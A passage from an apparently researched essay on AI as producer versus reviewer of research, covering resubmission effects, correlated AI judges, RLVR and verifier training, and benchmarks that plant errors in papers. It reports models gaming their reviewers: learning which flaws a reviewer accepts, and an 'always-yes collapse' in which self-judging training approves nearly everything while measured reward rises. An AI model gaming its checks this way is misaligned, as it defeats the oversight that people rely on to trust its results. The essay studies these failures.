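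Something similar may happen with whole papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models acting as reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people. The difference doesn't by itself show that the extra accepted papers were unsound.

### Trying again until the reviewer accepts

A producer that can try many times has more chances to get a flawed paper accepted. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting a flawed paper each time it sees it, and its verdicts are independent, the paper has a 65% chance of being accepted within ten submissions. If every rejected paper in the invented example could be resubmitted up to nine times, the reviewer would eventually accept nearly all the sound papers and 65% of the unsound ones. Precision would fall from 32% to 7.5%, barely better than accepting everything.

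In *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) modelled authors who know how good their paper is and can resubmit it until a prestigious conference accepts it. If the conference sets its bar at the quality it wants, substandard papers get in when their reviewers are too generous. It therefore has to set the bar higher, and the gap grows as authors become more patient or reviewers less accurate. An AI producer could be extremely patient, which would require a higher bar still. In the paper's simulations, based on real review scores, asking for more than three reviews per paper rarely helped, while better reviews often helped substantially.

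If an AI reviewer always gave the same paper the same verdict, a producer would gain nothing by resubmitting it unchanged, but could still change it slightly and resubmit. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that AI reviewers gave 36% of papers a higher overall score after automated superficial rewriting.

Letting a producer retry a question until the reviewer accepts an answer can lower the share of accepted answers that are sound. Suppose a producer gets half of its attempts right on easy questions and none right on hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. With the reviewer from the example, 75% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are sound. If the producer keeps trying until the reviewer has accepted an answer to every question, only 45% are, because most of the retries go to hard questions, where every accepted answer is wrong.

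Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that wrote up to 200 solutions to each programming task. Solutions were accepted if they passed a limited set of tests, then checked for correctness against a much larger hidden set. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts, because later accepted programs were mostly for hard tasks. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even if computing was free. When the harm was set high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

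Stroebl and colleagues also found that, among programs that passed the tests, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found weak models' errors easier to detect. A weak model submits so many wrong programs that they can make up a larger share of the accepted ones even if the tests catch most of them. Because of these wrongly accepted programs, some weak models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy no matter how many attempts they made.

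Training a producer on a reviewer's verdicts tests the reviewer more severely than repeated attempts do, because the producer learns which mistakes the reviewer accepts. Suppose the 10% false-accept rate comes from one kind of statistical error that the reviewer never notices and that appears in one unsound paper in ten. If making that error is easier than doing sound research, the reviewer may eventually accept nearly all of the producer's unsound papers, even though its false-accept rate on the original test would still be 10%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the same weakness wherever the checking program misses something.

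*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that training against an AI reviewer can improve a model or make it worse, depending on the reviewer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords, and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark that a program can grade exactly. With a separate, larger model as the reviewer during training, its score rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. With its own original version as the reviewer, the score did not improve. When the model reviewed its own answers and training updated it in both roles at once, the score fell to 55.1% after 400 steps, even as the measured reward went up. The model had learned to approve almost everything, which the researchers call "always-yes collapse". Extra training on labelled examples and a penalty for undeserved approvals prevented the collapse, but the best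 result was a gain of only about three points.

Training against an imperfect reviewer can work, at least when the reviewer is separate from the producer and the requirements are simple. To know whether the training worked, a developer still needs a test that the producer has not trained against.

### Why several reviewers may count as one or two

One remedy is to ask several reviewers and accept a paper only if all of them do. In the invented example, if the reviewers' errors were independent, two reviewers would raise precision from 32% to 81%. Three would raise it to 97%, but would also reject 27% of the sound papers. If the correlation between two reviewers' errors is ρ (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err on the same papers), they both accept an unsound paper with probability *f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the false-accept rate of each. With *f* at 10% and ρ at 0.56,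 that probability is 6%, compared with 1% for independent errors. If their verdicts on sound papers are just as correlated, precision is only 43%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation of 0.56 by asking language models which of two responses was better and comparing the errors they made on a set with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

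The researchers express the loss as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is as uncertain as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. The three frontier models count as 1.4. Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.56, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than two.

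The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. Adding judges whose errors are independent helps little if those judges are often wrong. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the three frontier models (93.3%).

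Lu and colleagues recommend a reviewer that reasons differently from the producer, but the newer results suggest that choosing a model from another company may not be enough. On the same comparisons, errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Using a different type of system may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, although some of these may reflect unclear grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters. Neither study tested its judges on reviewing research, but both give reason not to treat agreement between AI reviewers as independent confirmation, especially when a safety assessment combines many AI-reviewed results.

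### Which standard AI is likely to meet first

When a program can check the results, as with formal proofs, AI will probably be reliable enough to produce research before it is reliable enough to review it. A success rate of a few percent can be enough for a producer, because the program can find the successes without an AI reviewer. But the program has to test what people care about, as the 50 correct but irrelevant answers to Erdős problems show.

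Where checking takes judgement, the easiest standard to meet is probably the assistant's. An assistant can be useful even if it misses many flaws and raises false objections, because a person filters its output, as a proof checker filters a weak producer's. AI producers working under close supervision may become useful at around the same time, but people have to examine a whole result to reject it, which usually takes longer than checking a single objection.

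The next standard is for a reviewer that decides which low-stakes work to accept. If half the submissions are sound and it is enough for 80% of accepted papers to be sound, a reviewer that accepts 90% of sound papers can also accept up to 22% of unsound ones. The hardest standard is for a reviewer that is the only check on high-stakes research from a producer that is often wrong, can try many times and has trained against the reviewer. AI systems will probably produce useful research under human supervision well before any reviewer meets that standard.

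That doesn't settle whether AI reviewers or AI producers will come first when both have to work alone. For 95% of the results to be sound, an unchecked producer must fail no more than 5% of the time. If half of all submissions are sound, a reviewer that accepts 90% of the sound ones can accept no more than 4.7% of the unsound ones. The reviewer's standard is stricter than the unchecked producer's when sound work is rarer than that, and looser when it is more common. Better producers therefore make the reviewer's job easier, as long as their remaining mistakes don't become harder to catch at the same rate.

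## Does training on checkable answers favour production over judgement?

Which ability comes first also depends on what developers train. Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks the model's answers and the model learns to write answers that score higher. The program does all the judging, so the model only practises producing answers. If developers keep training models mainly this way, AI systems could become good at producing research long before they can review it.

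However, the program that marks answers can also mark a model's judgements about whether answers are correct. So the effect of RLVR on which ability comes first depends on how far practice at producing answers also improves judgement, and on how much developers train judgement directly.

### How RLVR works

For each training problem, RLVR goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several answers, each with its own reasoning.
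2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives it a reward, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

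A common algorithm for the last two steps is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO simplifies an older method, PPO, which needs a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do on each problem. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In that paper, a 7-billion-parameter model gained about four to six points on each of four mathematics benchmarks after this training.

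Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the advantage formula in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. For an answer with reward *r*, it is

A = (*r* − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.38, and the wrong answer has −2.65. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so under RLVR the model learns only from problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

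For each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, the algorithm multiplies the answer's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It stops rewarding a change once that ratio has moved too far from 1, which limits how much one group of answers can change the model. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a model that reaches the right answer by luck also becomes more likely to repeat the bad reasoning in that answer.

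### What the reward leaves out

None of these four steps requires the model to judge whether an answer is right. A model can still check its work while it reasons, and training rewards it when a check turns a wrong answer into a right one. But according to analyses that Chen and colleagues cite, most of the apparent checking in such models has little effect on the final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often declared incorrect proofs valid, even ones with obvious logical flaws.

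RLVR also needs a checker, and most research questions don't have one. Training on mathematics problems never rewards a model for noticing that a clinical trial lacked a proper control group, or for designing a good trial. Without a checker, RLVR can't train either ability directly, so both depend on skills carrying over from other tasks.

When a program can check the answers, RLVR does favour production, but the program can also do much of the reviewing, as it does for formal proofs. The difficult cases are projects that are only partly checkable. A system trained on code and benchmark scores may be able to run an experiment and improve a score without having learned to judge whether the score answers the research question.

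Developers can also make more tasks checkable. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model writes the checking programs. It only has to state the rules a solution must satisfy, so it can set problems it couldn't solve itself. Accuracy rose faster with rewards from these checkers than with rewards based on answers the model had written. Like training on the best of several attempts, this method uses models' greater skill at checking to improve what they produce.

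### Training a model to give verdicts

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on a standard set of mathematics problems. One copy of each model learned to solve the problems, and another learned only to judge its own solutions. The second copy wrote eight solutions to each problem, a program marked them, and the model earned a reward for each verdict that agreed with the program's mark. The researchers dropped problems on which all the solutions were wrong. They kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a model that always gave the same verdict would have been right only half the time.

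To test judgement, they had each model judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. To test production, they used six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Correct verdicts before training | Correct verdicts after generation training | Correct verdicts after verification training | Problems solved after generation training | Problems solved after verification training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
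| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models that get better at generation do not get correspondingly better at verification. The two smaller models support this, since generation training barely changed the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle one's worse. But the 7-billion-parameter model fits the conclusion poorly, because generation training raised its accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from verification training. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results leave open the possibility that generation training improves judgement more in larger models.

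*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) also reports a small carry-over from solving to checking. After RLVR on solving problems, Qwen3-8B became slightly more helpful as a checker of its own work.

These accuracy figures could also hide a rise in false accepts, like the one Lu and colleagues found when reasoning models judged their own answers.

More surprisingly, verification training improved problem-solving, although the model earned no reward for solving anything. Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of training with the untrained model for the smallest model, scoring the most common of many answers to each problem. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 52.2% to 55.2% with verification training and to 54.2% with generation training. The models trained on verification also reasoned more briefly. The largest used about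 1,150 tokens per problem, compared with 4,460 after generation training. But it did worse on the AIME 2025 contest, solving 11.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% after generation training.

Chen and colleagues think the models learned to detect when their own reasoning was going wrong. To test this, they inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue them. The model trained to give verdicts recovered significantly more often than the others, while the model trained to generate solutions did little better than the original model.

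Another possible explanation is that solving a mathematics problem again is a good way to judge an answer to it, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards solving. If so, the benefit may be smaller in fields where a reviewer can't redo the research.

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's average score to 40.3%. So even a developer who cares only about production may have a reason to train judgement.

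### Training critics

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to criticise another model's answers to mathematics problems. The solver answers a question, the critic generates feedback on whether the answer is right and how to improve it, and the solver revises it. Rewarding the critic whenever the revised answer is correct seems natural.

This worked badly because the critics became too conservative and tended to leave wrong answers alone. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and 0 when the final answer was wrong. This made the critics too aggressive, and they led the solver to change correct answers. With each reward, the critics got better at recognising one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, but worse at recognising the other.

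Xi and colleagues solved this by training the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded only correct verdicts. The second also rewarded successful revisions, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained only to imitate example critiques gave correct verdicts 67.6% of the time. With the two-stage method it reached 85.2%, compared with 71.4% for the best method that rewarded only revisions. The solver's accuracy was 45.7% without a critic and 58.4% with the two-stage critic.

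Judgement can therefore improve a lot when developers reward it directly. But to train the critic, Xi and colleagues still needed to know which answers were correct. The critic also helped more on some mathematics datasets outside its training set than on others. It raised the solver's accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. On TheoremQA, whose questions require applying theorems, accuracy rose only from 19.4% to 21.4%.

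*Self-Trained Verification* also found that rewarding correct verdicts may not be enough. When the Qwen3-8B checker was trained on verdicts alone, its feedback over several rounds of checking and revising helped the solver only slightly more than an untrained checker's did. The paper's full method did much better, raising the solver's accuracy on the set of hard problems to 27.4%, compared with 17.8% for a model four times as large without a checker.

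### Training a judge of proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further by dealing with proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can reliably mark. Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A verifier then learned to predict these grades. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematician's, so it got 0.5 for grading a fatally flawed proof as having only minor errors and 0 for grading it as complete.

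Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a 0 gets full marks even if it invented the flaw it describes. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's reviews too, and trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. After they added this to the reward, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed equally accurate. The quality scores came from the meta-verifier, so the measured improvement depends on its judgement.

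The researchers then trained the proof writer on the verifier's grades. The writer also had to review its own proof, because without training for this it tended to mark its proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find a flaw. Its reward weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the quality of the self-review at 0.24. A writer with a worthless proof scores 0.24 for reviewing it accurately and 0 for rating it perfect, while a perfect proof with an accurate review scores 1. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and used it as the starting point for the writer, so reviewing came before producing in the training.

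Better proof writers make subtler mistakes, so the verifier needed new graded proofs. In the last two rounds, the researchers replaced human graders with an automatic procedure. The verifier reviewed each proof many times, and repeated meta-verification checked any flaws it reported. If enough confirmed reviews agreed on the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If no review found a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to human experts or left them out.

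This works because a reported flaw is easier to confirm than to find, as in the search argument. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every review missed a flaw, the procedure would label the proof as correct, and the verifier would learn to accept similar proofs.

Using a large amount of computation, the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the final proofs. When the system couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. This is evidence for meaning (b), that a model can recognise good work it can't produce. Other benchmarks directly test how accurately current systems grade proofs by others.

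### When a model marks its own training

Developers can also use a language model to assign rewards for tasks that no program can mark. In instruction-following experiments by Dash and colleagues, one model turned each request into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, and another checked the answer against that list. An answer that met two of three requirements got two-thirds of the full reward.

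Checklists made the judging easier, with most of the improvement in false rejections. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole answers, it rejected 52% of the correct ones and accepted 34% of the incorrect ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, it rejected 13% of the requirements that the answer met and accepted 28% of those that the answer didn't meet.

The quality of the checklist also mattered. After 200 steps of training with this judge, the model scored 75.1% on IFEval when its original version wrote the checklists and 82.4% when the stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote them. With the true requirements as the checklist, it scored 85.9%, close to the 87.2% it reached when a program marked everything exactly. A large part of the problem was therefore knowing what to check, which in research often takes taste.

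Partial credit is also a poor fit for research. A paper that met nine of ten requirements would get 90% of the reward even if the one it failed was that the data be real. A developer could make some requirements compulsory, but would have to know in advance which ones.

Having the model judge its own answers while it trains is riskier. Dash and colleagues found that this can lead to the "always-yes collapse" described earlier, in which the model approves almost everything. With a separate judge, a model can only increase its reward by writing answers the judge already rates highly. If the same parameters control both writing and judging, the model can also increase its reward by judging more leniently, and the training algorithm does not favour better answers over leniency. Shared blind spots add to the problem, because the model is often most overconfident about the answers it produces most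 easily.

The labelled examples that helped prevent the collapse included recent answers from the model itself for which its repeated verdicts were clear. Penalising undeserved approvals too strongly reduced the benefit. More votes per requirement seemed to help, as the score was 77.0% with eight votes and 76.3% with three.

The proof writer in DeepSeekMath-V2 also judged its own work, but a separate verifier trained on mathematicians' grades decided its reward. Chen's models judged themselves too, but a program marked their verdicts. In both cases, the model couldn't raise its reward just by judging itself more leniently. For research without such an outside standard, developers would have to rely on verdicts from people or another model, and those verdicts contain errors.

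### Evidence from larger models

The finding that training models to generate answers does little for their judgement comes from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Dash and colleagues trained one model with 7 billion parameters. Xi and colleagues mainly used models with 3 and 7 billion, and ran some tests on one with 72 billion. Chen and colleagues went no higher than 7 billion because of the computing required, and they say that larger models may behave differently.

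DeepSeekMath-V2, which is built on a much larger model, shows that training can produce a capable judge of proofs at that scale. But Shao and colleagues didn't compare equal amounts of training in producing and judging proofs, so their results can't show whether one skill lags behind the other when developers train both.

Some evidence from frontier models suggests that recognition comes first, although it concerns facts and not research. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller open models learned to confirm facts before they could produce them, and report that natural experiments on frontier models showed the same pattern. In the smaller models, the ability to confirm a fact also survived further training better than the ability to produce it. But updating a fact could leave a model accepting both the old answer and the new one. A reviewer with this fault might know about a correction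 and still pass a paper that relied on the original error.

### Expensive to check, or no agreed standard

Research tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a forum post about measuring AI capabilities, calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but success is hard to check. By that definition, a large clinical trial with an agreed measure of success is fuzzy, because checking the treatment takes years. It isn't fuzzy in Leike and Bowkis's sense, because experts would agree on the result once they had it. Judging whether a paper is important is fuzzy in both senses.

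*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* draws a similar distinction when it lists what makes a task easy to train on. People must agree on what a good solution is. Checking should also be fast, possible for many solutions at once, closely related to true quality, and able to rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Developers can often make checking faster and check more solutions at once by spending more on equipment, but they can't create agreement in the same way.

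Training may still be possible when answers can be checked but checking is slow or expensive. Developers can wait for results, pay for replications or use cheaper versions of the task. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested the last option for AI research in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model could practise by training small image classifiers and earn rewards for better ones. Partial progress can be measured too, so a developer who wants training to run twice as fast can see when they are halfway to that goal. Greenblatt expects the skills learned on these smaller tasks to carry over to full-scale AI research fairly well, but not amazingly well.

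Patel was more doubtful about new ways of thinking, such as scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size and training data. Scaling laws were very useful, but testing such an idea takes much longer than testing a small change to a training program. Greenblatt replied that machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He thinks AI systems mainly lack taste about the details of experiments, and that this is improving. If he is right, training on small checkable tasks could produce a capable AI researcher that was never trained to review other people's work.

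Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar distinction. It predicts much stronger short-term performance on large software projects that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas.

Training might favour judgement when checks are expensive. In Chen's experiment, generation training needed marks for about a million answers (128 problems with eight answers each, for 1,000 steps). If each mark required a $1,000 laboratory test, the marks would cost about $1 billion. A reviewer in training can give eight verdicts on a paper that has been marked only once, and developers can reuse that mark later. Decades of published replications could supply some of the first marks, but developers would still need new ones as producers improved and their errors became subtler.

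More money doesn't solve the problem when there is no agreed standard. On the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, collecting more human verdicts would only repeat the same errors. A reviewer trained on those verdicts and a producer trained to satisfy that reviewer could both score higher without the research improving. Training will therefore probably work sooner on tasks that have an agreed standard but are expensive to check.

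AI systems may still improve at hard-to-check work without direct training on it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models released over three years on the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The models made steady partial progress long before their results looked useful. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade. Some tasks that seem impossible to check may therefore become checkable once the attempts are good enough. This is only one task, so it is an illustration.

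Alignment research faces a further obstacle, which *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls tasks that are "unsafe to verify". The most direct way to test a proposal for controlling an AI system far more capable than people would be to build such a system and see whether the proposal works, but if it failed, it might be too late to try again. Researchers who want to make AI systems more capable can usually just train a model and measure it. If alignment research has no safe tests that are nearly as direct, training on checkable results will improve AI systems' ability to produce capabilities research faster than their ability to produce or review alignment research. The post treats the existence of such tests as a central point of disagreement over whether automated alignment research can keep up.

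## How well do AI reviewers find errors in papers?

Reviewing a paper takes several skills, and an AI system can be good at some of them and bad at others. *PaperCritic* (2026), a project to train AI reviewers, follows the machine learning journal TMLR in separating a paper's soundness from its interest and its clarity. A paper is sound if accurate and convincing evidence supports its claims. For comparing AI reviewers, a finer division is more useful:

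- checking details: whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, whether the numbers agree, whether the mathematics is right, and whether the code does what the paper describes
- finding flaws in the method, such as a missing control group
- judging whether the conclusions follow from the results
- judging whether the work is new and important
- weighing the faults to reach a verdict

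Checking details is the crispest of these tasks, while judging importance and reaching a verdict are fuzzy. Finding flawed methods and unsupported conclusions is in between, because experts often agree that a flaw is real once someone points it out, even if few of them would have found it. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, add that a reviewer needs background knowledge to assess a method, but can mostly judge from the paper alone whether the findings and conclusions are supported.

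### How error-injection benchmarks work

Researchers can't count the errors a reviewer misses unless they know which errors a paper contains, so most benchmarks plant errors in papers. A language model makes a small change to a paper's source file, an AI reviewer reads the altered paper, and a judge (usually another language model) decides whether the review mentions the planted error. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 test cases built this way from peer-reviewed papers. Each planted error undermines one of the paper's key claims, and the AI reviewer has to identify where it is.

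Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran one of the most detailed tests of this kind. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine learning preprints from one day in July, all too recent for the tested models to have seen in training. They kept a clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies with up to four planted errors each, for a total of 357. The errors were of four types, and each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions:

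- Citations: a subtle error changed a percentage quoted from another paper from 14.3% to 16.5%, and a blatant one reversed what the cited paper had concluded.
- Numbers: a clear error gave a computing time of 6 minutes where the stated 200-fold speedup implied 4, and a blatant one turned 14 galaxies into 140 in the abstract.
- Mathematics: a subtle error flipped the sign of a minor term, and a clear one replaced a sum with a product.
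- General issues: a subtle error was a typo, a clear one cited "preliminary checks" that appeared nowhere else in the paper, and a blatant one made the abstract contradict the results.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Planting an error by editing one sentence leaves the rest of the paper unchanged, so a careful reader can often find the error by noticing a contradiction. But a researcher who misunderstands a dataset at the start of a project may write a paper that is consistent and still wrong throughout. Planted errors can also be ones that few authors would make. In one altered paper, 40% of a set of models were described as physically impossible and "the remaining" 75% as acceptable.

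Some edits have the opposite problem and barely count as errors. One "subtle" citation error just deleted the word "Schechter-like" from a description of a model introduced in an earlier paper. The edited sentence is vaguer but still true, so a reviewer who ignored it did nothing wrong. *SciReview* avoids some of these problems by having experts in each field plant a few natural conceptual errors and leave out mistakes that a reviewer could catch just by looking something up.

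The judge makes mistakes too. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark of planted contradictions, researchers found 50 reviews that correctly identified the contradiction, but the judge, OpenAI's o3, recognised only 87% of them. Zubeldia and colleagues found the opposite bias when one of them checked 132 of their judges' decisions by hand. The checker disagreed with five, all of which had credited the reviewer with a detection. Rejecting those five would lower the detection rate for the paper in question from 35% to 31%.

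### Twelve AI reviewers and 357 planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve AI reviewers. Six were single models, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each given two different prompts. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other was almost 6,000 words of instructions. Two more reviewers were Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and download papers, with each of the same prompts. Three were systems that other groups had released. The last was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies and has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues.

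The table gives results for the five strongest setups that used detailed instructions. In each cell, the first figure is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning. The last column shows what share of the objections to clean copies the judges considered clearly false.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | All planted errors | False objections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
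| Skepthical | 47%, 53% | 80%, 91% | 74%, 78% | 82%, 84% | 70.6%, 76.7% | 2.8%, 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18%, 58% | 80%, 91% | 76%, 91% | 73%, 84% | 61.3%, 81.1% | 3.4%, 13.0% |
| Claude Code | 27%, 60% | 91%, 87% | 71%, 71% | 56%, 76% | 61.0%, 73.3% | 3.5%, 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21%, 58% | 79%, 84% | 55%, 78% | 58%, 69% | 53.3%, 72.2% | 5.2%, 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11%, 27% | 58%, 58% | 45%, 62% | 36%, 58% | 37.3%, 51.1% | 5.6%, 22.7% |

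Each figure for a single type of error is based on at most 45 errors, which makes many of the figures uncertain by ten percentage points or more in either direction, but the large differences are still informative. The best systems, built on models from the first half of 2026, found most of the wrong numbers and faulty equations, but in astrophysics every system missed more than half of the citation errors.

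Blatant errors were easier to find than subtle ones, though not always. The next table shows averages for all the reviewers except two that found almost nothing.

| Error type | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
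| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General issues | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| General issues | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The dip for general issues occurs because the "subtle" errors of this type include typos, which are easy to spot, while the "clear" ones include methods that don't match the results and evidence that doesn't exist. The reviewers missed more than half of the clear errors, which are probably the ones in the benchmark that most resemble a serious flaw in real research.

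### Knowing what to check

The instructions made a large difference. Given the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's score by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning. So a model may score low on a benchmark with a short prompt because it didn't look for the errors, even if it could have found them.

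Claude Code's records show that in astrophysics, when it got the one-sentence request, it only read the paper and replied. When it got the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check calculations across the papers, and it found 91% of the wrong numbers. But it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical has to download the cited papers it checks, which probably explains its large lead on astrophysics citations. That lead disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned much of the literature.

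When Skepthical's citation and number modules missed a planted error, it was mainly because they had never selected the claim for checking. So even a reviewer with a perfect method of checking can miss errors if it doesn't select the right claims from the hundreds of statements in a paper.

Skepthical's overall lead also depends on the prompt given to the single models. Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a third prompt of 471 words that only named the four kinds of error and gave brief examples. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors, close to Skepthical's 71%, though 17% of its objections to clean copies were false. Skepthical cost about $2.41 and took 24 minutes per paper, compared with 55 cents and two minutes for the average single model with detailed instructions.

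Two small open models did far worse. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences, found fewer than 2% of the errors in either field. The other model, the detector from *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), found fewer than 3% of the new errors. *PaperAudit-Bench* reports that training on its collection of errors can teach small models to detect errors effectively, so success on one error benchmark may not carry over to another.

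*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that developers should stop training AI reviewers to imitate human reviews or predict human scores, because human reviewers have little time and often rely on superficial signs of quality. It proposes that AI reviewers instead run checks and produce evidence that people can inspect. OpenReviewer's result fits this argument, but OpenReviewer is also much smaller than the frontier models, so its failure doesn't show how much of the problem is due to imitation.

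Different setups often found different errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical was best at finding citation errors and Claude Code with detailed instructions was best at finding errors in numbers, and their detections were almost independent on both types. Skepthical caught 80% of the errors in numbers and Claude Code caught 91%, so only about 2% escaped both. This is more encouraging for combining reviewers than the results of Hossain and colleagues, who found that AI judges were highly correlated, although those judges compared pairs of answers and had no tools. Running a script and reading a paper closely are different enough that they fail on different papers.

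### False alarms and real faults in clean papers

For the false objections in the table, Zubeldia and colleagues measured the share of a reviewer's objections that were clearly wrong. Most systems stayed below 10%. This differs from the rate of false rejections, because a wrong objection needn't lead to rejection. It is the more useful measure for an assistant, since a higher share of wrong objections wastes more of an editor's time.

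Objections to mathematics were much less reliable than others. For the stronger systems combined, 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. These figures are less certain than the detection rates because the judges had no list of right answers, they agreed with each other only moderately, and no human checked their judgements.

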